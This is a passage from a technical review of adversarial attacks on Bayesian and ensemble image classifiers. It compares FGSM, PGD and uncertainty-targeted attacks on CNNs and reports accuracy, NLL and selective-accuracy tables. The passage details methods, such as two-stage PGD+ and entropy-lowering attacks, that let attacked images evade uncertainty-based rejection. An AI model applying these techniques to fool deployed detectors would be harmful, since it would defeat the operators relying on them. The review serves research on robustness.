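Two earlier papers had found Bayesian CNNs more accurate under FGSM. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared six Bayesian versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, with an ordinary one. On German traffic signs in 43 classes, FGSM at ε = 0.10 in the maximum norm lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 28.8%, while the Bayesian networks scored between 53.4% and 60.0%. At ε = 0.15, the ordinary network scored 28.3% and the Bayesian ones between 39.9% and 42.8%. Networks in which only the classifier was Bayesian did nearly as well as fully Bayesian ones.

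The comparison was unfair because Pang and colleagues computed all the attacked images using the ordinary network, so that network faced a direct attack while the Bayesian networks faced only a transfer attack. A second ordinary network, trained separately, might have done just as well as the Bayesian ones.

The reported perturbation sizes suggest another problem. FGSM normally moves at least one pixel by the full ε, so the perturbations should measure 0.10 and 0.15 in the maximum norm. Pang and colleagues report averages of 0.071 and 0.104. The simplest explanation is that FGSM left about 30% of the images unchanged, perhaps because their gradients had vanished. This would also explain why the ordinary network's accuracy stayed near 28% when ε increased.

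If so, the Bayesian networks' scores include many clean images. Assuming the networks classified those images as accurately as the rest of the clean test set, their accuracy on the images the attack changed was only about 36% to 45% at ε = 0.10, and 15% to 19% at ε = 0.15.

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Uchendu, Menart and colleagues attacked the Bayesian networks directly. They placed a Gaussian distribution over the weights of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer CNN, and tested it on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of aircraft from 30 manufacturers. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most ε, with ε up to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. In every experiment, at least one Bayesian network was more accurate under attack than the ordinary networks, and the difference was larger on the aircraft. But even the best aircraft classifier labeled only 58.6%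 of clean images correctly.

Uchendu and colleagues also used attacks that average over random draws, which suits a random network better. But their formula averages separate log-probabilities, which is the weaker form of the attack. Feng and colleagues note that neither paper released its code, so nobody could check it for the errors they had found elsewhere.

### Rejecting the uncertain answers

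Feng and colleagues then tested whether they could still use uncertainty to identify the network's mistakes. They measured average selective accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, rejecting the answers with the highest predictive entropy first. When the network misclassifies every attacked image, random rejection scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 87.5 by their straight-line approximation, or about 84.7 when calculated exactly.

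FGSM leaves some attacked images correctly classified, and this raises both limits. If the network classifies a share a of the mixed images correctly, random rejection scores a, and the exact calculation for a perfect detector gives

best possible score = a(1 − ln a)

For HMC on MNIST, a is the average of 99.3% and 21.4%, or about 0.604. Random rejection therefore scores 60.4, and a perfect detector scores 90.8. The table shows these limits beside the measured scores. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the same mixture, averaged over the same rejection rates.

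| Dataset and network | Method | Random rejection | Measured | Best possible | Average NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small CNN | HMC | 60.4 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 1.51 |
| | Dropout | 54.8 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 1.70 |
| | Mean-field | 50.9 | 75.0 | 85.3 | 2.48 |
| | Function-space | 70.6 | 88.5 | 95.2 | 0.42 |
| FashionMNIST, small CNN | HMC | 62.6 | 76.2 | 91.9 | – |
| | Dropout | 55.7 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 2.77 |
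| | Mean-field | 53.3 | 62.0 | 86.8 | 4.15 |
| | Function-space | 58.3 | 69.6 | 89.7 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Dropout | 60.3 | 77.0 | 90.8 | 2.67 |
| | Mean-field | 66.0 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 1.61 |
| | Function-space | 68.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 1.08 |

Every measured score is above that of random rejection. The clearest case is the mean-field network on MNIST, which misclassified 97.4% of the attacked images. Rejecting its uncertain predictions still raised the score from 50.9 to 75.0. Sending the uncertain images to a person would have caught many of these mistakes.

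The function-space network scored highest on MNIST, but mostly because it classified more of the attacked images correctly. Rejecting images by uncertainty closed 73% of the gap between random and perfect rejection for this network, compared with 86% for HMC and 87% for dropout. On CIFAR-10, the three networks closed between 55% and 64% of the gap. On FashionMNIST, the figures ranged from 26% for mean-field to 60% for dropout.

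It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from being Bayesian, since Feng and colleagues don't report selective accuracy for a deterministic network. Such a network also has predictive entropy, and a single FGSM step may leave some of its mistakes near a decision boundary, where entropy is high. They again found that epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement between the sampled networks, was no more useful as a warning than total uncertainty.

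FGSM also suits this test because a single step from a correctly classified image tends to raise uncertainty. In Feng and colleagues' histograms, uncertainty was no lower on FGSM images than on clean images. Under PGD, most scores were lower than those for random rejection.

### Log-likelihood on the same images

A uniform guess still scores 2.30 here, whatever the mixture or rejection rate. The mean-field network scored worse than a uniform guess on MNIST and FashionMNIST, as did the dropout network on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The function-space network stayed below 2.30 on all three datasets. On clean images alone, every network averaged 0.20 or less.

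An average NLL below 2.30 is not as reassuring as it seems, because half of the images are clean and add very little to it. If the network rejected images at random, an average of 1.51 would mean an NLL of about 3 on the attacked images.

The averaging also gives the most confident answers much more weight. Images in the most confident 1% count at every rejection rate, and count for more as other images are rejected, so they get about 5.2 times their normal weight. Images in the most uncertain 1% count only when nothing is rejected, so they get a hundredth of their normal weight. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average NLL. This weighting makes the average useful to an operator who rejects uncertain answers, but it isn't the NLL of all the attacked images.

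### A direct measurement of the loss

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua measured the NLL of attacked images directly. They mainly studied defences, but they also attacked an undefended Bayesian CNN as a baseline. This CNN, trained on MNIST, had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a mean-field posterior over all its weights.

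The attack took one gradient step with a Euclidean length of 2, presumably on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. As described, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the attack is closely related to FGSM but isn't FGSM. An FGSM perturbation of the same length would change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07, much less than the standard 0.3. For a linear model, a step along the gradient does at least as much damage as a sign step of the same length.

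| | Clean images | After one gradient step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 96% | 32% |
| NLL | 0.12 | 6.95 |

After the attack, the network's NLL was three times that of a uniform guess, so by this measure a user would have done far better to ignore its probabilities and guess uniformly. Arce and colleagues list no deterministic network for comparison, so the NLL might still have risen more slowly than an ordinary network's.

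The 32% accuracy and mean NLL of 6.95 give a range for the average NLL of the mistakes. With ten classes, a correct answer has an NLL between 0 and 2.30. If every correct answer had an NLL of 0, the other 68% of answers would average 6.95/0.68 = 10.2. If every correct answer had an NLL of 2.30, the mistakes would still average 9.1. When the network was wrong, the true class therefore had a typical probability (geometric mean) between about 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 9,000.

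The greater number of mistakes alone can't explain the rise in NLL. On clean images, 4% of the answers were wrong and the NLL was 0.12, so the average NLL of a wrong answer was at most about 3.0. The attack made wrong answers 17 times as common and raised their average NLL to at least three times its clean value.

Averaging over the posterior evidently gave little protection. As shown earlier, the NLL of an average over M networks exceeds the best member's by at most ln M, which is 4.6 for 100 samples. Even the best sampled network for each image would therefore need an average NLL of at least 4.5 on the misclassified images, which corresponds to a probability of about 1% for the true class. Nearly all of the sampled networks must have failed together on most of these images.

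### How the ranking can survive when log-likelihood fails

Selective accuracy depends only on how the images rank by entropy, while NLL depends on the probability of the true class, which entropy doesn't measure.

Suppose a ten-class network assigns 99.9% probability to the true class on every clean image and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. Suppose also that on every attacked image, it assigns 95% to one wrong class and 0.005% to the true class, and splits the rest among the other eight.

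| | Clean images | Attacked images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability | 99.9% (true class) | 95% (wrong class) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| NLL | 0.001 | 9.9 |

This network's entropy is 30 times as high on attacked images as on clean ones, so it detects attacks perfectly and gets the maximum selective accuracy. Its NLL on attacked images is as bad as the Bayesian CNN's NLL on the images it misclassifies.

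The same thing can happen when the predictions look much less confident. In examples that Arce and colleagues plotted, their undefended network's probabilities became more spread out after an attack. This spread raises the entropy, but the true class may still have almost no probability.

The scale of the logits can also be part of the problem. In a two-class example, the true class has a logit of 12 on a clean image and −6 on an attacked one. The attacked image has the higher entropy because its logit is closer to zero, and its NLL is 6.0. Dividing both logits by 4 gives 3 and −1.5. The attacked image still has the higher entropy, but its NLL falls to 1.7, while the clean image's NLL rises from almost zero to 0.05. Training on clean images discourages this rescaling because smaller logits make the correct predictions less confident.

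A good ranking is also less useful if the operator has to choose a threshold in advance. In the ten-class example, any entropy threshold between 0.01 and 0.30 catches every attack, but a threshold of 0.33, the entropy of a 90/10 split, catches none. Selective accuracy averages over every rejection rate, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on clean images would have worked.

### Calibration error under FGSM

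Neither selective accuracy nor NLL determines the calibration error. When a network misclassifies an image with an NLL of 10, it may assign 95% confidence to one wrong class or only 12% to each of several wrong classes.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy still gives a lower limit on the expected calibration error. To be calibrated on the attacked images, Feng and colleagues' HMC network on MNIST would need an average confidence of about 21%, which is close to a uniform prediction. Their mean-field network could not be calibrated, because its accuracy was 2.6% and confidence cannot fall below 10%. The flow network that Louizos and Welling attacked in 2017 probably had a low calibration error on MNIST, because its accuracy and confidence both fell to near chance.

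Direct measurements for Bayesian CNNs are rare. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) tested classifiers of facial attributes on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. FGSM lowered an undefended CNN's accuracy from about 89% to 23.7%. The paper reports that calibration error rose under attack, as did the epistemic uncertainty of a CNN with Monte Carlo dropout. It recommends using that uncertainty to flag suspicious images, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' results for FGSM. But its uncertainty table describes the increase only as a "sharp rise", so readers can't tell whether uncertainty rose enough to match the loss of accuracy.

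The benefit of Bayesian averaging on clean images is small compared with the calibration error an attack can cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added Monte Carlo dropout to two CNNs. Expected calibration error fell from 2.82% to 1.37% for GoogLeNet but hardly changed for a network based on VGG16, from 5.66% to 5.61%. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) used a score that is zero for perfect calibration and rises with overconfidence. For an ordinary, non-Bayesian network, the score reached 0.85 under PGD with a maximum perturbation of only 0.02.

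A network can be well calibrated on clean images and still give high confidence to wrong answers on attacked ones, so good calibration on clean images is weak evidence about attacked ones. Uchendu and colleagues measured calibration only on clean images and found that their Bayesian networks were less overconfident than the ordinary ones. They inferred that adversarial perturbations were less likely to fool the Bayesian networks, but that doesn't follow from calibration on clean images.

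## Does the uncertainty survive stronger attacks and attacks aimed at it?

In most of the Bayesian networks that researchers have tested, the uncertainty doesn't survive stronger attacks or attacks aimed at it. Under FGSM, rejecting the most uncertain answers still removed many mistakes. When Feng and colleagues replaced FGSM's single step with the 40 smaller steps of PGD, the same rule usually rejected the correct answers and kept the mistakes, even though they had aimed PGD only at accuracy. Attacks aimed at uncertainty can do similar damage with much smaller perturbations, and some do it without changing the predicted class.

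### Forty steps against accuracy

The test is again selective prediction on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, with the same perturbation sizes as for FGSM (measured in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1). PGD makes the networks misclassify nearly every attacked image, so random rejection scores 49 to 50 in every row below. The best possible score is about 84, and the worst possible is about 15.

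| Dataset and network | Method | Accuracy on attacked images | Average selective accuracy | Average NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small CNN, ε = 0.3 | HMC | 0.6% | 63.2 | 4.06 |
| | Dropout | 0.5% | 24.6 | 10.42 |
| | Mean-field | 0.6% | 35.3 | 8.75 |
| | Function-space | 0.6% | 38.8 | 7.48 |
| FashionMNIST, small CNN, ε = 0.1 | HMC | 6.7% | 47.7 | – |
| | Dropout | 5.4% | 31.9 | 9.34 |
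| | Mean-field | 5.5% | 30.7 | 9.23 |
| | Function-space | 5.5% | 30.9 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | Dropout | 4.2% | 22.9 | 10.64 |
| | Mean-field | 5.3% | 19.8 | 10.18 |
| | Function-space | 5.2% | 20.8 | 10.18 |

In ten of the eleven rows, an operator would have done better to reject images at random. The size of the change to the image can't explain this, because all of these networks scored at least 97.9 when Feng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε to half of the images.

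HMC on MNIST was the exception. Its uncertainty remained partly informative, closing 38% of the gap between random and perfect rejection, compared with 86% under FGSM. This is the best evidence in the study that a more faithful posterior helps. But on FashionMNIST, HMC scored slightly below random rejection, and Feng and colleagues say that the robustness of larger HMC networks remains an open question because training them takes too much computation.

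HMC had a lower average NLL and accepted fewer mistakes, but it was still extremely confident in the mistakes it accepted. Its selective accuracy of 63.2% means that 36.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the rejection rates. If the correct answers added nothing to the average NLL of 4.06, the wrong ones had an average NLL of 11.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60,000 for the true class. The same calculation for dropout gives 13.8, or about 1 in a million.

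The dropout figure may even be too low. In their cats-and-dogs test, Feng and colleagues added one millionth to each probability before taking its logarithm, to avoid a logarithm of zero. If they scored these networks the same way, the penalty for a mistake could not exceed 13.8, and the dropout networks had already reached that limit.

### Why the mistakes become confident

PGD keeps lowering the true class's probability after the network's answer becomes wrong, and most of what that class loses goes to the wrong class that is already ahead. In a single network, a small increase in the logit of a wrong class k raises the loss in proportion to pₖ, the class's current probability. If two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, a small increase in the first one's logit raises the loss 60 times as much as the same increase in the second's.

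The disagreement between sampled networks tends to disappear as well, because the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss gives most weight to the networks that the attack hasn't yet fooled. If nine of ten sampled networks give the true class a probability of 0.001 and the tenth gives it 0.9, the tenth gets 99% of the weight, so the next step acts almost entirely on the one network that still disagrees. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't make this correction.

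*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern for attacks that raise the probability of the most likely wrong class. The variance between the sampled predictions grows until the predicted class changes, then shrinks as the wrong class becomes still more probable. High variance is therefore a warning sign if the attack stops early, but continuing the attack removes it.

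Carlini and Wagner had already used this approach in 2017 against the detector from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, which relied on dropout variance. The detector caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly rejected only 1% of clean ones. Ledda and colleagues recount that an attack that also lowered the variance evaded the detector 98% of the time, although it needed notably large perturbations.

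### Lowering accuracy first and uncertainty second

Feng and colleagues then designed a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first stage moves the image away from the network's original prediction. The second starts from the resulting image and lowers the predictive entropy, staying within ε of the original image. Each stage takes 40 steps. The attacker doesn't need the true label because the first stage uses the network's own prediction instead. In their trials, this order worked better than using all 80 steps to reduce accuracy or attacking a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

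On MNIST, adding the second stage sharply reduced selective accuracy for two of the networks, from 35.3 to 20.3 for mean-field and from 38.8 to 17.5 for function-space, both close to the worst possible score. HMC fell only from 63.2 to 60.2. Dropout rose slightly, from 24.6 to 27.3, perhaps because PGD had already left little uncertainty to remove. On CIFAR-10, all three networks scored about 20 under both attacks. Their scores under the two-stage attack were 19.7, 19.9 and 20.1, which differ by less than the variation between runs. These scores do not support Feng and colleagues' description of function-space inference as more robust than the other two methods for ResNet-18.

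The first stage of the attack had to be changed for the dropout version of ResNet-50, tested on photographs of cats and dogs at ε = 10/255, because the gradients shrank during the attack. The modified attack first targeted the deterministic network obtained by switching dropout off, then lowered the uncertainty with dropout switched on again. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed. Shrinking gradients therefore gave this network little protection, since the attacker could get better gradients from its deterministic version.

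They also attacked uncertainty alone, in a task where accuracy hardly matters. A network trained on MNIST should be uncertain about a picture of a shoe, because any digit it predicts is wrong. On an equal mix of digits and unaltered FashionMNIST images, the four Bayesian networks scored about 84, almost the maximum. The attack then changed only the clothing images, to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions. PGD reduced the scores to 47.2 for HMC, 20.0 for dropout, 18.0 for mean-field and 15.5 for function-space.

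A single gradient-sign step with the same aim was weaker, but it still lowered the MNIST networks' scores to between 48 and 61. When networks trained on FashionMNIST were shown digits, one step lowered the dropout network's score from 77.1 to 40.5 and the function-space network's from 76.8 to 28.9. Random rejection would score about 46, so accuracy must have fallen as these two networks rejected more images, although Feng and colleagues say that FGSM was too weak to cause this. Whether FGSM leaves uncertainty intact, as it is reputed to, depends partly on what the attacker aims it at.

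### Steering the whole predictive distribution

Lowering or raising entropy is one of many things an attacker might want. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose an entire target distribution q over the classes and then look for the image x′ that brings the network's prediction closest to it:

minimise KL( q ‖ p(y | x′, D) ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

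KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the limit here is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If q puts all its probability on one class c, the divergence is −ln p(c), so minimising it pushes p(c) towards 1. If q is uniform over ten classes, minimising it pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities, which is the most uncertain output possible.

The gradient of this objective is the posterior average of the sampled networks' gradients divided by the posterior average of their probabilities. Estimating both averages from a few samples gives a biased ratio. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by computing the ratio with randomly chosen numbers of samples and combining the results. An attacker therefore only needs to draw samples from the posterior, and doesn't need a formula for it. They also built a simpler attack that steers a single average, such as the mean prediction.

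They tested both attacks on a small fully connected BNN trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each and a variational posterior that allows some correlation between weights. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, a collection of letters from A to J in the same format. Without an attack, the letters had higher entropy than the digits, as they should. A perturbation of length 0.5 nearly erased the difference. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is a change of about 0.018 per pixel, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual change for FGSM is 0.3.

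Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters, probably because entropy is low only when the sampled networks agree. If nine of ten networks give a letter all their probability on one class and the tenth puts all of its probability on another, the entropy is still 0.33. To raise entropy, the attacker only has to make some of the networks disagree or become less confident. Ledda and colleagues point out that false certainty lets mistakes through, while false uncertainty sends so many correct answers for checking that people may stop using the system.

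A network with ten units per layer is far smaller than any practical image classifier, and it isn't convolutional, so the exact perturbation size may not carry over to larger convolutional networks. Arce and colleagues also plot entropy under a one-step version of the attack, modelled on FGSM, and for a deep ensemble, which they could attack with only minimal changes to the method. They describe the one-step version's weakness most clearly for a BNN that predicts wine quality, where it was less stable and needed a larger perturbation to reach the attacker's target.

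### An earlier warning from Gaussian processes

Work on Gaussian process classifiers had pointed to the same problem years before, though the first results were fairly hopeful. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that attacks usually shifted the classifier's uncertainty, and they tried rejecting any input whose uncertainty fell outside the range covering 95% of clean inputs. This worked well on spam, except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. It gave mixed results on telling MNIST 1s from 9s, and worked badly on telling 3s from 8s and on malware.

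A year later, in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest perturbation that made a two-class Gaussian process give the wrong answer with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than on the original image. The search succeeded every time, although the confidence often fell just short, at about 94.8%. The condition on uncertainty barely increased the size of the perturbation needed. For distinguishing 3s from 8s, the average perturbation was 0.029 without the condition and 0.030 with it.

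They then tested the same images on a BNN that had not been used in the search. The BNN misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. When it misclassified images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network, it was generally uncertain, much as it was when it misclassified clean images. Its uncertainty was therefore a useful warning of attacks computed on a model without Bayesian uncertainty, but not of attacks computed to keep a Bayesian model's uncertainty low. They also noted that earlier tests of BNNs, including those of Louizos and Welling and of Rawat and colleagues, had used only simple FGSM attacks.

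### Damaging uncertainty while accuracy stays the same

An attacker can also change the network's confidence without changing any of its predictions. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) shift the input by one gradient-sign step that lowers the network's confidence when its prediction is right and raises it when the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the predicted class, they halve it and try again, up to 15 times.

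They tested the attack on CNNs trained on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.005 in the maximum norm. The dropout networks averaged 30 forward passes and used predictive entropy as their uncertainty measure. The error column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over all rejection rates.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | NLL, before and after | Error among accepted answers, before and after |
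| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 71.9%, 71.9% | 1.15, 3.85 | 9.0%, 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout | 71.7%, 71.9% | 1.14, 3.74 | 9.5%, 62.3% |
| VGG16, ordinary | 73.5%, 73.5% | 1.07, 4.00 | 8.1%, 57.2% |
| VGG16, dropout | 73.3%, 73.4% | 1.06, 3.73 | 8.6%, 50.3% |

Accuracy stayed the same while the NLL more than tripled, and most of the network's most confident answers were wrong. Averaging over dropout samples made little difference, and measuring epistemic uncertainty by the variance between ten passes didn't help either. Under the same attack, the error among MobileNetV2's accepted answers rose from 12.0% to 62.4%.

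Galil and El-Yaniv's strongest attack on the dropout networks targeted the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off. For MobileNetV2, this gave an NLL of 3.74, compared with 3.24 for a direct attack on the entropy. The deterministic network inside the Bayesian one was also the better target for the ResNet-50 detector.

The attack is limited in practice because the attacker has to know which answers are right, or have another model that can usually identify them. Saving the image in the usual 8-bit format would also erase many of the perturbations, which averaged about 0.0019 after the halving for both dropout networks, or half of one brightness level.

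Later papers also study attacks on calibration. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make a network underconfident, overconfident, as miscalibrated as possible or randomly confident, all without changing its answers. For example, if a ten-class network is right 90% of the time and an attacker could lower its confidence to just over 10% on correct answers and raise it to almost 100% on mistakes, the expected calibration error would be about 0.91, with accuracy still at 90%. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that an operator who monitors only predicted labels would not notice such an attack.

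Most of this later work used deterministic networks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that hardly anyone had tested epistemic uncertainty this way, largely because Bayesian models are unpopular among adversarial training researchers. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* argues that a Bayesian model gives attackers more targets, since they can attack the whole predictive distribution as well as the answer.

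### What one-step and transferred attacks can still tell us

The favourable FGSM results come from a weak attacker, who takes one step and ignores the uncertainty. An attacker with full access to the network has little reason to stop at one step, because 40 steps on a small image take very little computation. The operator also gains little by keeping the use of uncertainty secret, because PGD made the network's mistakes confident even though it didn't target uncertainty.

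But many attackers lack full access and must transfer attacks from a substitute model, so the results for these weaker attacks are more relevant to them. Rawat and colleagues found that transferred FGSM images raised a BNN's uncertainty much as direct ones did. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried their attack without access to the target's weights, using ten ResNet50 networks as substitutes and only the target's predicted labels. With ε = 0.05, ten times the earlier limit, the dropout version of MobileNetV2 reached an NLL of 2.15 and an error of 27.5% among its accepted answers. The damage was serious, but much less than with full access.

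Arce and colleagues withheld information from the attacker in regression problems, not image classification, and got mixed results. In a linear model, an attacker with different training data and a different prior tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction and failed at every perturbation size. Against the wine-quality BNN, an attacker who didn't know the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. Limited information was also enough in the Gaussian process attacks, where a substitute fitted to only 750 examples produced confident mistakes in a BNN.

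A more elaborate attack is not always better for an attacker with a substitute model. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, found that highly optimised attacks worked best on classifiers with sharply curved decision surfaces, while simpler attacks worked better on flatter surfaces. A one-step attack is therefore worth including in a test, though not as the only attack.

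Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy only at the standard perturbation sizes (ε), which are large enough for PGD to push an image far past the decision boundary. With a smaller ε, many attacked images might end up just past the boundary, where entropy is high, and rejecting uncertain answers could still catch them. They name this as a question for future research.

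## Do ensembles of ordinary networks behave the same way?

Ensembles of ordinary networks behave much like Bayesian neural networks under attack. Averaging several networks often slows the loss of accuracy under FGSM, but iterative attacks can still make the averaged prediction wrong. The members also tend to fail on the same perturbations, so their disagreement is a less reliable sign of an attack than it should be. We have less evidence about their probabilities because most studies of attacked ensembles report only accuracy.

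### Why separately trained networks disagree

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks. They trained each member on the full training set, with its own random starting weights and image order, and recommended five members. On ImageNet, going from one network to ten raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.3% and lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.96 to 0.79.

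Random starts are enough to make networks disagree because the loss surface has many separate low regions, or modes. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks from different starts reach different modes and make different predictions, while networks sampled along a single training run make similar predictions even when their weights are far apart. The paper suggests that popular variational methods also tend to stay in one mode, which could explain why ensembles often do better on unfamiliar data. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appears to be larger than the part from the choice of training data.

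The 2016 method can also use FGSM during training. Each member computes an FGSM version of every training image, with ε at 1% of the input range, and trains on both the original and the perturbed image. The purpose was to keep the predicted probabilities from changing abruptly near a training image. On MNIST, with fully connected networks, training this way improved accuracy and NLL more than adding perturbations with random signs did. On SVHN, with a CNN, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

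Those results are for unattacked images, and an ε of 1% is only a thirtieth of the usual MNIST attack, so they provide little evidence about whether the ensembles could withstand FGSM. In 2017, Louizos and Welling left deep ensembles out of their attack experiment because the members had been trained on adversarial examples.

### Attacking one member or the average

In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) trained ten small CNNs from different random starts and averaged their probabilities. They attacked this ensemble using either one member's gradient or the average of all ten members' gradients. The iterative attack took eight small gradient-sign steps. The table gives accuracy under attack, with ε measured in the maximum norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

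| Dataset and attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, average gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, iterative, ε = 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative, ε = 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

The ensemble was more accurate than a single network under FGSM, but much of the advantage disappeared when the attacker used all ten members. On MNIST it shrank from 23 percentage points to 7. The ensemble's 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within the 26.5% to 43.9% that Feng and colleagues found for Bayesian networks at almost the same ε, though the architectures differ.

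Under iterative attacks on MNIST, the ensemble surprisingly kept 88.8% accuracy when the attacker used all ten members' gradients, but only 65.2% when the attacker used one member's gradient. Using all ten should do more damage. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients point towards different local maxima and counteract one another.

The way the attack weights the members is probably part of the reason. Averaging the members' separate gradients makes the attack weaker, because much of the perturbation is used on members that are already fooled. This affects FGSM less because it computes its only gradient at the clean image, before it has fooled any members.

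The step size also weakened the attack. Eight steps of ε/8 move a pixel to its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and a single reversal leaves it at three quarters of the limit. The 88.8% result is therefore poor evidence that ensembles resist iterative attacks.

### An ensemble, a Bayesian network and a random-set network

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) compared four networks based on ResNet-50 over a range of small perturbations: an ordinary CNN, a Bayesian network that used a form of Laplace approximation, a three-member ensemble (an "epistemic neural network"), and a random-set network. The random-set network assigns belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes, and converts these beliefs into class probabilities. Manchingal also trained a standard deep ensemble of five networks but did not attack it.

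The first table gives accuracy under FGSM, with pixels presumably scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and network | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, CNN | 99.1% | 98.3% | 94.8% | 72.6% | 49.8% | 38.1% | 32.4% |
| MNIST, Bayesian | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 80.5% | 47.7% | 34.3% |
| MNIST, ensemble | 99.1% | 98.6% | 93.0% | 51.5% | 35.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% |
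| MNIST, random-set | 99.7% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 92.1% | 41.5% | 20.9% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian | 90.0% | 24.0% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 91.6% | 62.3% | 42.6% | 24.1% | 16.4% | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random-set | 93.5% | 63.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 60.4% |

Excluding the random-set network, the ensemble did worst on MNIST from ε = 0.01 upwards but best on the attacked CIFAR-10 images at every ε. The Bayesian network did best on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it did worst up to ε = 0.02 and only slightly better than the CNN after that. So neither the ensemble nor the Bayesian network was reliably better than the other, or than a single CNN.

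The same networks did as follows under PGD with ten steps of 1/255.

| Dataset and network | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, CNN | 99.1% | 98.9% | 55.4% | 14.0% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, Bayesian | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 33.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| MNIST, ensemble | 99.1% | 98.4% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 9.9% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
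| MNIST, random-set | 99.7% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 92.1% | 23.8% | 2.5% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian | 90.0% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 91.6% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, random-set | 93.5% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-10 almost vanished. At ε = 0.01 its accuracy was 42.6% under FGSM but 4.4% under PGD.

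These values of ε are hard to compare with those in other studies because Manchingal enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels. An attack on an enlarged image can change 49 times as many values as an attack on the original CIFAR-10 image, which may be why such small perturbations did so much damage.

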